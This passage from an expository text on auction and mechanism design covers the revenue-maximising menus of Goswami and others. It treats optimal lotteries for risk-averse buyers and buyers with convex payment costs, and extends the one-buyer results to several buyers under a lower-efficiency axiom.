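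The second property is that the *indirect preference*, which assigns to each type the indifference curve through its own bundle, is continuous. This means that whenever a sequence of types rises or falls towards a limit, their bundles approach one that the limit type finds as good as its own. If the limit type preferred the bundle being approached, it would copy one of the nearby types, and if it preferred its own, one of the nearby types would copy it.

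Monotonicity of the mechanism and continuity of the indirect preference don't imply each other. Suppose utility is θq − t and the seller sells at a price of 1 to types below 1, refuses types between 1 and 2, and sells at a price of 2 to types above 2. Types 1 and 2 are both indifferent between buying and not buying at the prices on either side of the refusal region, so the indirect preference is continuous. But the mechanism isn't monotone, and type 3 would report 0.5 to pay 1 instead of 2. If the seller instead sells at a price of 1 only to types of 3 and above, the mechanism is monotone, but the indirect preference isn't continuous, because type 3 gains 2 while types just below it gain nothing. Type 2.9 would therefore report 3.

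For a finite menu, the two properties together are also sufficient. A menu of three bundles shows why. Let a = (0, 0), b = (2, 1/2) and c = (7, 1). By monotonicity, the lowest types get a, those in the middle get b, and the highest get c. There are no gaps in the order of types, so a single type R₁ marks the boundary between a and b. Types just below R₁ get a and types just above get b, and continuity then requires R₁ to be indifferent between the two. In the same way, a type R₂ marks the boundary between b and c and is indifferent between those. Once the seller has chosen the bundles, single-crossing leaves only one candidate for each of these special types, and the rest of the mechanism follows:

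| Type | Bundle |
|---|---|
| below R₁ | a |
| between R₁ and R₂ | b |
| above R₂ | c |

Each special type is indifferent between two bundles and may get either one. The special types are 4 and 10 with utility θq − t, and 8 and 90 with utility θq − t², but the mechanism has the same structure in both cases.

No type gains by lying. A type between R₁ and R₂ prefers b to a because it is above R₁, and prefers b to c because it is below R₂. A type above R₂ prefers c to b and b to a, so it also prefers c to a. Kartik and Kleiner call the general version of this step, which extends the result from nearby misreports to all misreports, a fundamental result for types on a line.

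The special types have to come in the right order. If the payment for b rises to 4 and utility is θq − t, the type indifferent between a and b is 8, and the type indifferent between b and c is 6. Nobody then chooses b, because every type that prefers b to a also prefers c to b. If the payment for b is 3.5, type 7 is indifferent among all three bundles. Only type 7 might choose b, and a single type has probability zero.

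With an infinite menu, a mechanism can have both properties and still give buyers a reason to lie. In Goswami's counterexample, utility is θq − t, types lie between 1 and 2, and type θ gets a winning probability of θ − 1 for a payment of (θ − 1)/3. Higher types get more and pay more, and bundles change smoothly with the type. Extra probability costs only 1/3 per unit, and every type values a unit at 1 or more, so every type would report 2. Type 1.5, for example, gets a utility of 0.58 from reporting honestly and 1.17 from reporting 2.

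Continuity is a strong condition on a finite menu because the bundle has to jump somewhere, and the type at the jump must be indifferent between the two bundles. When bundles change gradually, there are no jumps to restrict. The counterexample violates the envelope formula, under which a buyer's gain rises with the type at the rate q. For type 1.5, the gain rises at a rate of 5/3, while q is 1/2. In a finite menu, q is constant between special types, so the formula holds there automatically, and continuity extends it across those types.

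### Choosing the best finite menu

The seller can now search over menus and special types instead of over all mechanisms. Suppose she allows herself at most l bundles. Let R₀ be the lowest type, Rₗ the highest, and μ(R, S) the prior probability of a type between R and S. Goswami's program is to maximise

t₀μ(R₀, R₁) + t₁μ(R₁, R₂) + … + tₗ₋₁μ(Rₗ₋₁, Rₗ)

subject to these constraints:

- The lowest type likes (t₀, q₀) at least as well as (0, 0).
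- Each special type Rₖ, for k from 1 to l − 1, is indifferent between (tₖ₋₁, qₖ₋₁) and (tₖ, qₖ).
- Payments, winning probabilities and special types never fall as k rises.
- No payment exceeds the most that the highest type would pay for the object.

There are 3l − 1 unknowns, two for each of the l bundles and one for each of the l − 1 special types. If the lowest type is willing to participate, so is every other type, because higher types also like the first bundle at least as well as nothing, and their own bundle at least as well as the first.

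A solution exists because revenue is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set. Revenue is continuous because no single type has positive probability, so a small shift in a special type affects few buyers. The set is bounded because payments have a ceiling and types lie in a closed interval. To show that it is closed, Goswami proves that if each type in a sequence is indifferent between two bundles, and the types and bundles all converge, then the limit type is indifferent between the limit bundles. The solution may list several bundles on one special type's curve, but the seller can drop the ones in the middle without losing revenue.

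The argument can fail with other constraints. Goswami notes that q could stand for quality and considers a seller who must offer three fixed qualities, each at a strictly higher price than the last. The permitted prices then do not form a closed set, so revenue may approach its supremum without reaching it.

Restricting the menu to l bundles loses the seller little revenue if l is large. Goswami (2024), in *Approximate Revenue from Finite Range Mechanisms*, proved that finite menus can come as close as desired to the revenue of any strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism. The seller sorts the original bundles into brackets by payment, such as 0 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.02, keeps only the cheapest bundle in each bracket (or the limit, if there is no cheapest one), and lets the buyer choose again.

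No type moves to a lower bracket. The cheapest bundle in a type's bracket originally went to that type or to a lower one, and whichever type got it liked it at least as well as anything cheaper. If a lower type got it, then by single-crossing the higher type also likes it at least as well as anything cheaper. So each type pays at least the bottom of its old bracket, and the seller loses at most 0.01.

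So if one finite menu is at least as good as every other finite menu, it is optimal among all mechanisms. But such a menu may not exist, because each increase in l may allow a further improvement. Goswami also leaves open how to solve the program in general, since this depends on the preferences and the prior.

### The fixed price again

For θq − t, the program is simple. Type θₖ is indifferent between neighbouring bundles when tₖ − tₖ₋₁ = θₖ(qₖ − qₖ₋₁). Each step up the menu therefore sells some extra probability, at a price of θₖ per unit, to every type above θₖ. If the menu starts at (0, 0), expected revenue is the sum of

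θₖ(1 − F(θₖ))(qₖ − qₖ₋₁)

over all the steps. Differentiating with respect to θₖ gives the condition

f(θₖ)/(1 − F(θₖ)) = 1/θₖ.

The left side is the *hazard rate*, the density of types at θₖ relative to the share of types above θₖ. The right side is the slope of type θₖ's indifference curve, which falls as θₖ rises. If the hazard rate never falls, the two sides can be equal at only one type θ*. As Goswami concludes, all the steps must then happen at θ*, so the menu consists of (0, 0) and the object for certain at a price of θ*. For the uniform prior between 0 and 1, the condition is 1/(1 − θ) = 1/θ, and the price is again 1/2.

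The hazard rate assumption guarantees a single candidate, but the fixed price is optimal even without it. The sum above is the revenue from a random price that takes finitely many values, so the random-price argument from the previous section applies.

Goswami also gives an example in which the types have no common order. Half of the buyers have utility θ√q − t/2, the other half have θq^(1/3) − t/3, and θ is uniform between 1 and 5 in both halves. Each half is single-crossing on its own. A buyer in the first half would pay up to 2θ for the object, and a buyer in the second up to 3θ. The best price is therefore 5 for the first half and 7.5 for the second.

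If the seller can't tell the halves apart, she can't charge both prices, because everyone would take the lower one. The best single price for the mixture is 6, which earns 3.75 on average, compared with 3.91 if she could tell them apart. Lotteries might recover some of the difference, but the program can't be used to find out, because some curves from one half cross curves from the other half twice. The types therefore have no order that determines which of them choose which bundle.

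### When each further payment hurts more

*Optimal Auctions with Convex Perceived Payments* (2016) applies the utility θq − t² to advertisers whose production costs rise faster than the length of their advertisements. Higher types must still win at least as often as lower types, but expected revenue no longer equals the expected virtual value. Revenue can even exceed the buyers' total value for what they get. For example, a buyer of type 1/4 would pay up to 1/2 for the object, since (1/2)² = 1/4.

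Goswami finds that when types are uniform between 1 and 2, the seller should sell to everyone at t = 1. This is correct, and virtual values give a quick proof. Because the envelope formula determines t², the average of t² is at most the average virtual value of the types who win. Here the virtual value is 2θ − 2, which is never negative and averages 1, so the average of t² is at most 1. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of t is also at most 1, and selling to everyone at 1 achieves this bound.

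Goswami's own argument has a gap. Goswami fixes the payment for the certain object and the type θ₂ at which buyers start to choose it, then considers whether the seller could gain from a lottery (t₁, q₁) that attracts types from θ₁ to θ₂. Type θ₁ must be indifferent between the lottery and nothing, and type θ₂ between the lottery and the certain object. These two conditions leave only one of the three numbers t₁, q₁ and θ₁ free. But Goswami eliminates θ₁ and then varies t₁ and q₁ separately, as if only one condition had to hold.

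The argument doesn't depend on the lowest type being 1, so if it were valid, it would also rule out lotteries when types are uniform between 0 and 1. Goswami doesn't work out that case, but it is easy to check. A seller who offers the object only with certainty and wants to sell to types above θ can charge √θ and earn √θ(1 − θ). The best cutoff is 1/3, with a price of 0.577 and revenue of 0.385.

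Now suppose she also offers a 1 in 100 chance of the object for 1/30. Types above 1/9 prefer this to nothing. To keep types above 1/3 buying the certain object, she has to lower its price from 0.577 to 0.575. She gains 1/30 from each type between 1/9 and 1/3, which adds 0.0074 to average revenue, and loses 0.0013 on types above 1/3, so revenue rises to 0.391.

The lottery is profitable because small payments reduce the buyer's utility very little. Type 1/9 would pay 1/30 for the 1 in 100 chance, thirty times what the same type would pay with utility θq − t. For a small winning probability ε, the revenue from the lottery is proportional to √ε, while the revenue lost on the certain object is roughly proportional to ε, so the gain exceeds the loss when ε is small enough. When types are uniform between 1 and 2, the best fixed price already sells to everyone, so no excluded types are left to buy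 a lottery.

Larger lotteries do better still:

| Menu, apart from (0, 0) | Special types | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| (0.577, 1) | 0.333 | 0.385 |
| (0.087, 0.05) and (0.591, 1) | 0.151 and 0.360 | 0.397 |
| (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 1) | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.400 |
| q = 8θ³ for t = √6θ² up to θ = 1/2, then (0.612, 1) | every type up to 1/2 | 0.408 |

The last menu is optimal, with expected revenue of 1/√6. To prove this, let w(θ) be what type θ pays under this menu, and t(θ) what it pays under any other strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism. Since (t − w)² is never negative, t is at most (t²/w + w)/2. The average of w is 1/√6, so it is enough to show that the average of t²/w is at most 1/√6.

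If the winning probability steps up by d at type s, type s must be indifferent, so t² rises by sd for every type above s. The average of t²/w then rises by d times

s ∫ₛ¹ dθ/w(θ).

This expression equals 1/√6 when s ≤ 1/2 and the smaller value 4s(1 − s)/√6 when s > 1/2. The steps add up to at most one, so the average of t²/w is at most 1/√6, and so is the average of t. Equality requires t = w for almost every type. No finite menu can satisfy this, so here the seller can always gain by adding bundles.

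The same proof works for any regular prior with lowest type 0 and a smooth density f. Types with a positive virtual value get the object for certain, as with linear utility. Lower types buy lotteries and pay an amount proportional to θ²f(θ), which rises with the type because the prior is regular. If utility is θq − t, the seller only needs to know the type at which the virtual value is zero, but if it is θq − t², she also needs to know the density at every type below that one.

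## One risk-averse buyer who pays only on winning

A buyer with utility q√(θ − t) pays t only on winning and values the resulting gain at its square root. For this buyer, as for the one with utility θq − t², the seller can earn more than a fixed price would by adding lotteries. If types are uniform between 0 and 1, the best fixed price, 1/2, earns 0.25, and the best menu earns 2 − √3, or about 0.268. These figures assume that the seller can't charge a buyer who loses, a restriction that a later section removes.

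### Preferences with a payment bound

This buyer's preferences are not monotone everywhere, because he is indifferent to t when q is zero and to q when t equals θ. When t exceeds θ, his utility is undefined because it involves the square root of a negative number.

For a risk-neutral buyer, Goswami restores monotonicity by using the average payment qt instead of t. To cover risk-averse buyers as well, Goswami keeps t and weakens the assumptions. A *restricted classical* preference has its own payment bound and ranks only bundles with payments up to that bound. It meets four conditions:

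- If q is positive, the buyer strictly prefers a lower payment.
- If the payment is below the bound, the buyer strictly prefers a higher q.
- Every bundle with q = 0, and every bundle with a payment equal to the bound, is exactly as good as (0, 0).
- Small changes in a bundle never make its ranking jump.

For q√(θ − t), the bound is θ.

The old definition of single-crossing fails for these preferences because every type is indifferent among all bundles with q = 0, so the types' indifference curves share that line. Goswami therefore applies the condition only where q is positive and t is below both types' bounds. In that region, higher types have flatter indifference curves, so the curves of two different types meet at most once.

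Richness means the same as before. For example, the type indifferent between (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.8) is about 0.528. Richness also implies that every positive payment t is some type's bound, because some type must be indifferent between (0, 0) and getting the object for certain and paying t. Higher types have higher bounds, so we can label each type by its bound.

With these changes, a finite menu again sorts the types into intervals separated by special types who are indifferent between neighbouring bundles. Goswami adds a tie-breaking rule that gives (0, 0) to any type who gains nothing from its bundle.

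### The seller's program

Suppose the menu consists of (0, 0) and m other bundles, and type θₖ is indifferent between bundle k and the one before it. The seller maximises

q₁t₁[F(θ₂) − F(θ₁)] + … + qₘtₘ[1 − F(θₘ)]

subject to

qₖ₋₁√(θₖ − tₖ₋₁) = qₖ√(θₖ − tₖ)

for every k, with payments, winning probabilities and special types all in rising order. Revenue now contains the products qₖtₖ, because the seller collects only when the buyer wins. The indifference constraints are no longer linear in payments and probabilities, but Goswami points out that a best menu of any given size still exists.

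Squaring both sides of a constraint makes it easier to solve:

θₖ = (qₖ²tₖ − qₖ₋₁²tₖ₋₁)/(qₖ² − qₖ₋₁²).

### Why a small lottery pays

Suppose types are uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller charges 1/2. She then adds a lottery that gives the buyer the object with a small probability ε, at a price of 1/4 paid only on winning. Types between 1/4 and 1/2 take the lottery. They make up a quarter of all types and each pays ε × 1/4 in expectation, so the lottery brings in ε/16 from them on average.

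The lottery would also attract types who used to buy for certain. Type 1/2 would get a utility of ε√(1/4) = ε/2 from it. To keep this type buying for certain, the seller has to cut the sure price by an amount d with √d = ε/2, so d = ε²/4. The buyer gets this discount with probability 1/2, so it costs the seller ε²/8 on average.

With ε = 0.1, the seller gains 0.00625 and loses 0.00125. Halving ε halves the gain but quarters the loss. If the buyer were risk-neutral, the discount would have to be ε/4, which would cost the seller ε/8, twice the gain from the lottery.

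Squaring the buyer's utility gives another way to see where the extra revenue comes from. This doesn't change which bundles the buyer prefers, because the utility is never negative, so q√(θ − t) represents the same preferences as q²(θ − t). The second utility describes a buyer who is risk-neutral about money but treats a chance q as q². *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (Chawla, Goldner and colleagues, 2017) studies buyers like this, who undervalue uncertain gains. Its model comes from prospect theory, which psychologists developed to explain choices that no utility function for money can account for.

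When the chance of winning is 1/10, such a buyer weights the price by only 1/100, but the seller collects it with probability 1/10. If the seller charged this buyer upfront, the utility would be q²θ − t. This is the risk-neutral problem with q² in place of q, so a fixed price would be optimal again. Chawla and colleagues also find that charging upfront generally earns less than charging only on winning.

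### The best menu for uniform types

Solving the program for menus of different sizes gives the following results.

| Lotteries on the menu | Sure price | Types who buy for certain | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | above 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.414 chance at 0.369 | 0.522 | above 0.554 | 0.261 |
| 0.234 chance at 0.301, 0.565 chance at 0.426 | 0.529 | above 0.577 | 0.264 |
| a different lottery for every type below 0.634 | 0.536 | above 0.634 | 0.268 |

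In the last menu, each type θ up to the cutoff b = √3/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.634 wins with probability (θ/b)^(1+√3) and pays about 0.845θ if it wins. For example, type 0.3 wins with probability 13% and pays 0.254 if it wins, while type 0.5 wins with probability 52% and pays 0.423. Types above b win for certain and pay 0.536.

This menu is optimal, and the proof starts from the squared utility. If we write Q for q² and T for q²t, the buyer's squared utility is θQ − T, which is linear in T. The envelope formula for risk-neutral buyers therefore gives T(θ) = θq(θ)² − ∫₀^θ q(s)² ds. The seller's revenue from type θ is qt, which equals T/q, so it is

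θq(θ) − (1/q(θ)) ∫₀^θ q(s)² ds.

Let w be the winning probabilities in the proposed menu and q those in any other. Since a square is never negative,

q(s)²/q(θ) ≥ 2q(s)w(s)/w(θ) − q(θ)w(s)²/w(θ)².

(The difference between the two sides is q(θ) times the square of q(s)/q(θ) − w(s)/w(θ). Types with q(θ) = 0 bring in no revenue and cause no difficulty.) Substituting this into the revenue formula and adding up over all types shows that the other menu earns at most ∫ q(s)G(s) ds, where

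G(s) = s + (1/w(s)²) ∫₀^s w(θ)² dθ − 2w(s) ∫ₛ¹ dθ/w(θ).

The exponent 1 + √3 and the cutoff b are the values that make G(s) zero for every s below b. Above b, G(s) equals 4(s − b). Since q is at most 1, no menu can earn more than the integral of 4(s − b) from b to 1. This integral is 2(1 − b)² = 2 − √3, which is what the proposed menu earns.

The seller would not gain by making the winner's price random either. The buyer would need compensation for the extra risk, and the random price would be relatively more attractive to higher types, whom the seller wants to keep away from the lotteries. Maskin and Riley prove a similar result for a broad class of smooth utilities. They also warn that a menu can satisfy their first-order conditions without being optimal, because the incentive constraint is not convex. This difficulty doesn't arise with the square root, because the revenue formula above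 is concave in the winning probabilities.

### Three zones of types

Maskin and Riley prove that, with a single buyer, all types above some cutoff below the maximum get the object for certain. The seller holds back the object from a type to make that type's bundle less attractive to higher types. Near the maximum, there are too few higher types for this to be worthwhile.

They also show that the seller refuses to sell to the lowest types. Together, the two results mean that the lowest types never win, those in the middle win with a probability between 0 and 1, and the highest always win. Both results assume that the density does not fall too steeply and that buyers do not become more averse to a given risk as they get richer.

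If q stands for quality instead of probability, buyers in the middle zone get a product below top quality, even though quality costs the seller nothing. This zone is empty when the buyer is risk-neutral.

The square-root example has the upper two zones but not the lowest. Every type above zero has some chance of winning, although for type 0.1 it is only 0.6%. The example falls outside Maskin and Riley's theorem, which requires a smooth utility that is also defined for losers who pay. Buyers with a smooth utility are almost neutral towards small risks. The lowest of these types have little to gain or lose, so the seller treats them much like risk-neutral buyers and excludes them. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so a buyer with this utility is as averse to small gambles as to large ones, in proportion to the stakes.

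### A buyer who pays whether or not he wins

Siedner (2020), in *Optimal Selling With Risk-Averse Agents*, studies a risk-averse buyer who pays whether or not he wins. The buyer's utility is θq minus the disutility of paying, which rises faster than the payment. If we measure payments by this disutility, the buyer becomes risk-neutral and the seller's revenue becomes a concave function of the amount she collects in these units, so the seller is in effect risk-averse.

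Siedner proves that there is a unique optimal mechanism and that payments and winning probabilities change continuously with the type. The types who get the object for certain are exactly those who would buy at the optimal fixed price if utility were linear. Under the uniform prior, these are the types above 1/2.

This cutoff is the same as with a risk-neutral buyer. Every type who gets the object for certain pays the same amount, so an extra unit of utility collected from any of them brings in the same revenue, and the seller faces the same trade-off at the cutoff. When the buyer pays only on winning, revenue is T/√Q, so a given T brings in more revenue when the winning probability Q is slightly below 1. The seller therefore gives fewer types the object for certain, and the cutoff rises to 0.634.

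Siedner's result requires the buyer's marginal disutility of payment to be positive at zero, which rules out θq − t². For that utility, Siedner shows only that types below the usual cutoff are not certain to get the object. The optimal menu derived earlier for types uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 still has a cutoff of exactly 1/2.

Siedner's introduction illustrates the value of lotteries with a buyer who is equally likely to be willing to pay 10 or 30. Payments of 3, 10, 25 and 30 reduce his utility by 3, 20, 75 and 120. A fixed price of 30 earns 15. Siedner proposes offering a 33% chance for 3 and a sure sale at 29, which would earn 16 if each type chose the option intended for it. But the high type would choose the lottery, which gives him a utility of 0.33 × 120 − 3 = 36.6, while the sure sale gives him at most about 30. With a 15% chance for 3 and a sure sale at 28, each type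 is willing to choose its intended option, and the seller earns 15.5.

Lotteries may add very little revenue when the buyer always pays. Suppose paying t lowers the buyer's utility by eᵗ − 1 and types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Siedner's formulas give an optimal menu that excludes types below 0.414, sells lotteries to types between 0.414 and 0.5, and sells the object for certain to types above 0.5 at a price of 0.376. This menu earns 0.2049, while the best fixed price earns 0.2044. In the square-root example, by contrast, lotteries raise revenue by 7%.

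### More risk aversion, more revenue

The proof for the square root extends to utilities of the form q(θ − t)^(1/k), where a higher k means more risk aversion. The case k = 1 is risk neutrality, and k = 2 is the square root. Under the uniform prior, the optimal menu sells for certain to types above √(2k − 1)/(1 + √(2k − 1)) and earns

k/(1 + √(2k − 1))².

With k = 5, types above 3/4 buy for certain at 5/8, and any lower type θ wins with probability 4θ/3 and pays 5θ/6 if it wins. Revenue is 0.3125, compared with 0.41 when k = 41. As k grows, revenue approaches 1/2, the buyer's average value for the object. This agrees with Chawla and colleagues, who find that the seller can extract nearly all of the buyer's value when risk aversion is extreme.

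The seller has to know both k and the prior to design these menus. A fixed price of 1/2 doesn't require knowing k and earns 1/4 whatever k is, because a buyer facing a fixed price takes no risk. With uniform types, it therefore earns at least half of the optimal revenue. Chawla and colleagues prove that the best fixed price for a risk-neutral buyer also guarantees some constant fraction of the optimum for other priors, as long as the buyer's risk aversion is not too extreme.

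### How the menu changes with the prior

A change in the prior changes every bundle on the menu for a buyer with utility q√(θ − t), whereas it changes only the price for a risk-neutral buyer with a regular prior. If F(θ) = θ², so that high types are more likely than under the uniform prior, the same method gives another optimal menu, in which the winning probability is a power of θ up to a cutoff.

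| | Uniform prior | F(θ) = θ² |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price, and its revenue | 0.500, earning 0.250 | 0.577, earning 0.385 |
| Winning probability below the cutoff | (θ/0.634)^2.73 | (θ/0.687)^3.79 |
| Payment on winning below the cutoff | 0.845θ | 0.883θ |
| Sure price above the cutoff | 0.536 | 0.607 |
| Bundle for type 0.5 | 52% chance at 0.423 | 30% chance at 0.442 |
| Revenue from the optimal menu | 0.268 | 0.405 |

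Under the second prior, the seller has more to lose when high types choose lotteries, so she makes the lotteries less attractive.

In general, wherever the winning probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and rises with the type, it has to satisfy

θf(θ) + (f(θ)/q(θ)²) ∫₀^θ q(s)² ds = 2q(θ) ∫_θ¹ (f(s)/q(s)) ds.

The left side is the seller's direct gain from raising the winning probability of type θ, and the right side is what she then loses on higher types. The winning probability of one type depends on those of all the others and on the density at every higher type. A power of θ solves the equation for these two priors, but most priors have no such simple solution. This is why Goswami calls finding the exact optimum for the risk-averse buyer "a computational problem". Chawla and colleagues also find no closed form for the optimal menu in their model, because payments are not linear in the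 winning probabilities.

A seller with the wrong prior can still earn more from lotteries than from the best fixed price. If she offers the menu designed for uniform types when F is θ², she earns 0.396. For the true prior, the optimal menu earns 0.405 and the best fixed price earns 0.385. If she makes the opposite mistake, she earns 0.262, again between the best fixed price and the optimum.

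## From one buyer to many by letting only the highest type win

If a seller solves the one-buyer problem separately for each of several buyers, she might promise the same object to two of them. Goswami avoids this with an axiom called *lower-efficiency*, under which a buyer can win only if their type is strictly higher than everyone else's. The seller can then solve a one-buyer problem for each buyer, as long as she considers only types above the highest rival's. This produces Myerson's auction when the buyers are identical and risk-neutral, and otherwise a workable auction that is often not the best one.

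### Promising the object twice

Goswami's example has two buyers with utility θq − t² and types uniform between 1 and 2. With one such buyer, the seller should sell to every type at a payment of 1. If the types are 1.1 and 1.2, applying this solution to each buyer separately gives both of them the object for certain, so their winning probabilities add up to 2.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) describes the same obstacle for auctions of several objects. In any strategy-proof mechanism, each buyer picks the best bundle from a menu that may depend on the other buyers' reports but not on their own. The menus are *compatible* if the buyers' combined choices never exceed what the seller has.

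Wang and colleagues point out that scaling down the winning probabilities whenever they add up to more than one breaks strategy-proofness. Suppose the seller offers each of two risk-neutral buyers the object at half the rival's report, and halves both probabilities and payments if both accept. If the buyers truthfully report values of 8 and 6, the prices are 3 and 4, both accept, and the first buyer gains (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. If the first buyer reports 13 instead, the rival's price rises to 6.5 and the rival refuses, so the first buyer gets the object for certain at 3 and gains 5.

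### Fixing the other reports

Once we fix the reports of all buyers but one, the remaining buyer faces a one-buyer mechanism. Goswami's theorem for n buyers assumes that each of these one-buyer mechanisms has a finite menu. Under this assumption, the n-buyer mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each one-buyer mechanism is monotone and has a continuous indirect preference, as in the one-buyer case. The proof is short because strategy-proofness is defined for each buyer with the others' reports fixed.

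The theorem covers incentives but not compatibility. To make the menus compatible, the seller could choose all of them in one large program, with a constraint for every profile of types. Goswami looks for a condition that lets the seller keep the small programs.

Goswami also considers requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility, so that each buyer's menu would no longer depend on the rivals' reports. This works well for θq − t, because a buyer who averages over the rivals' types still has utility linear in the average payment. With θq − t², the buyer's utility depends on the average squared payment, while the seller collects the average payment. A buyer who always pays 1 and a buyer who pays 2 a quarter of the time have the same average squared payment, but the seller earns 1 from the first and an average of 1/2 from the second. This problem doesn't arise when the rivals' reports are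 fixed, because each bundle then has a single payment.

### The axiom and the proposition

Under lower-efficiency, a buyer whose type is equal to or below some rival's type has no chance of winning. The seller may keep the object, so the outcome need not be efficient. Nobody wins if buyers tie for the highest type, but ties have probability zero when types are continuous. Some strategy-proof mechanisms violate the axiom, such as one in which the seller lets a favoured buyer choose from a menu and ignores everyone else.

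Let s be the highest type among a buyer's rivals. Goswami's proposition is that the whole mechanism is strategy-proof and individually rational if the one-buyer mechanism for types from s upwards has both properties for every buyer and every set of rival reports.

The proof depends on type s, which has no chance of winning by the axiom and so pays nothing by individual rationality. Since type s has no reason to lie, it likes (0, 0) at least as well as any bundle offered to higher types. By single-crossing, every type below s strictly prefers (0, 0) to those bundles, so the lower types won't lie either. Types above s like their own bundles at least as well as (0, 0), so they have no reason to pose as a type below s.

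At most one buyer has the strictly highest type, so changing the menu for one buyer and one set of rival reports never makes another menu infeasible. The seller can therefore optimise each menu separately, and the result is the best strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism that satisfies the axiom. If types are correlated, she uses her prior over the buyer's type, conditional on the rivals' reports.

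In the example with types 1.1 and 1.2, the higher type wins and pays √1.1, or about 1.05, the price at which type 1.1 would be indifferent between buying and not buying. The virtual-value argument used earlier for one buyer shows that a sure sale at √s is optimal for every rival type s in this example.

### Myerson's auction again

Now suppose the buyers are risk-neutral and share a prior F whose hazard rate never falls. If the highest rival type is s, the seller chooses a price p of at least s to maximise p(1 − F(p)). This revenue rises up to the type θ* whose virtual value is zero, and falls after that. The best price is therefore the larger of s and θ*.

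Together, these prices make up the second-price auction with a reserve of θ*, which Myerson derived from virtual values.

If s is above θ*, the seller would earn more from this buyer at a price of θ*, but the axiom rules out that price. Types between θ* and s would get nothing, so they would report a type above s to buy at θ*.

### Two buyers with square-root utility

Goswami calls the extension to n buyers "immediate" for risk-averse preferences too. The same procedure does apply, but the seller has more work to do.

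Take two buyers with utility q√(θ − t), who pay only on winning, and let types be uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the rival's value is 0.5. Type 0.5 must gain nothing from the menu, so no bundle can have a price below 0.5. If the seller offers a chance q at a price of 0.5 to types from 0.5 up to c, and a sure sale to types above c, the sure price has to be c − q²(c − 0.5). Her expected revenue from this buyer is then

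0.25 + q(1 − q)(c − 0.5)/2 − (1 − q²)(c − 0.5)².

The best choice of q satisfies q² + q = 1, so q is about 0.62. Types from 0.5 to 0.595 take the lottery, and higher types buy for certain at 0.559. Averaged over all the buyer's possible types, including those below 0.5, revenue is 0.256, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price.

Repeating the calculation for other rival values gives a different menu each time:

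| Rival's value | Lottery | Types who take it | Sure price | Revenue from this buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.369 or less | 41% chance at 0.369 | 0.369 to 0.554 | 0.522 | 0.261 |
| 0.5 | 62% chance at 0.500 | 0.500 to 0.595 | 0.559 | 0.256 |
| 0.6 | 82% chance at 0.600 | 0.600 to 0.635 | 0.611 | 0.240 |
| 2/3 or more | none | none | the rival's value | 0.222 or less |

With a risk-neutral buyer, the rival's value only puts a floor under the price, so the seller can find θ* once and use it for every rival. With square-root utility, the floor also removes the low-priced lotteries. This lowers what the remaining types can get by posing as lower types, so the seller can raise the sure price and improve the lottery. For a rival value s between 0.369 and 2/3, the best winning probability q to offer in the lottery satisfies q² + q = s/(1 − s), so it changes with s. Most other priors give no such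 formula, and the seller has to solve the program again for each rival type.

With unlimited lotteries, the best menu against a rival value of 0.5 earns 0.2565. It starts with a 44% chance of getting the object at 0.5, and types above 0.642 get it for certain. A seller who reused the optimal one-buyer menu and deleted only the bundles priced below 0.5 would earn 0.254.

The menus with one lottery earn about 0.428, and the menus with unlimited lotteries earn about 0.433, averaged over the rival's type and summed over both buyers. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns 0.417. A first-price auction with no reserve earns 4/9, or 0.444, because these buyers bid two-thirds of their value, while risk-neutral buyers would bid half. The highest type also wins in the first-price auction, so it satisfies the axiom. It earns more than the menus because it is only Bayesian incentive compatible.

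### When a lower type should win

Myerson's auction for buyers with different priors sometimes sells to the buyer with the lower value, which lower-efficiency forbids. In the earlier example, Alice's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 2. Under lower-efficiency, the seller offers the object to Bob at a price of 1, and to Alice at 1/2 or Bob's value, whichever is larger. If Alice's value is 0.8 and Bob's is 1.2, Bob wins and pays 1, whereas in Myerson's auction Alice wins and pays 0.7. Expected revenue under lower-efficiency is 29/48, or about 0.60, which is less than Myerson's 31/48 but more than the 0.56 from a second-price auction with the best common reserve.

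The axiom also rules out ironing, because ironing sometimes lets the lower of two types win. The lost revenue can be small. For Bulow and Roberts's prior, the best lower-efficient auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 35. It earns about 0.05 less than the ironed auction, which earns 38.

Irregular priors can also make the price jump. Under Hartline's prior, a buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 3 with probability 3/4 and uniform between 3 and 8 with probability 1/4. The best price under the axiom equals the rival's value when that value is between 2 and 2.89, but jumps to 4 when the rival's value is between 2.89 and 4. So if the values are 3 and 3.5, the object stays unsold, although Myerson's auction would sell it.

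In *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2023) find a reason to let lower bidders win even when the prior is regular. The seller in their model knows only that values lie between a and b. She judges a strategy-proof mechanism by its worst case, comparing its expected revenue with what she could have earned on average if she had known the buyers' values. They call a mechanism *standard* if only the highest bidder can win, much as in lower-efficiency.

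If a is close enough to b, every standard mechanism does strictly worse than the best *pooling auctions*. A pooling auction sells to the highest bidder if the highest bid is above a threshold, and otherwise to a buyer chosen at random. For example, let values lie between 1 and 2, with two buyers and a threshold of 1.5. If both values are below 1.5, a random buyer wins and pays 1. If only one is above 1.5, that buyer wins and pays 1.25, the price at which a buyer with value 1.5 is indifferent between buying for certain and having an even chance of buying at 1.

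A second-price auction with a reserve of 1.5 would earn nothing when both values are below 1.5. The pooling auction always sells, but it gets less from the high types because they could settle for the random draw. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that when the seller maximises the worst-case ratio between her revenue and that benchmark, she always needs some pooling. Her reason for pooling differs from Myerson's, because the worst priors in their problem are regular and she would not pool if she knew that one of them was the true prior.

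### When losers should pay

Individual rationality at every profile means that a buyer with no chance of winning pays nothing, so under lower-efficiency the seller collects from at most one buyer. This limits revenue when each additional dollar a buyer pays hurts more than the last, because two moderate payments can then raise more than one large one. It also rules out the penalties and insurance for losers that can raise revenue from risk-averse buyers.

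Goswami suggests two alternatives to the axiom for sellers of something divisible, where q is a share instead of a probability. One such seller is a soft-drink firm that licenses vendors to sell some of its brands.

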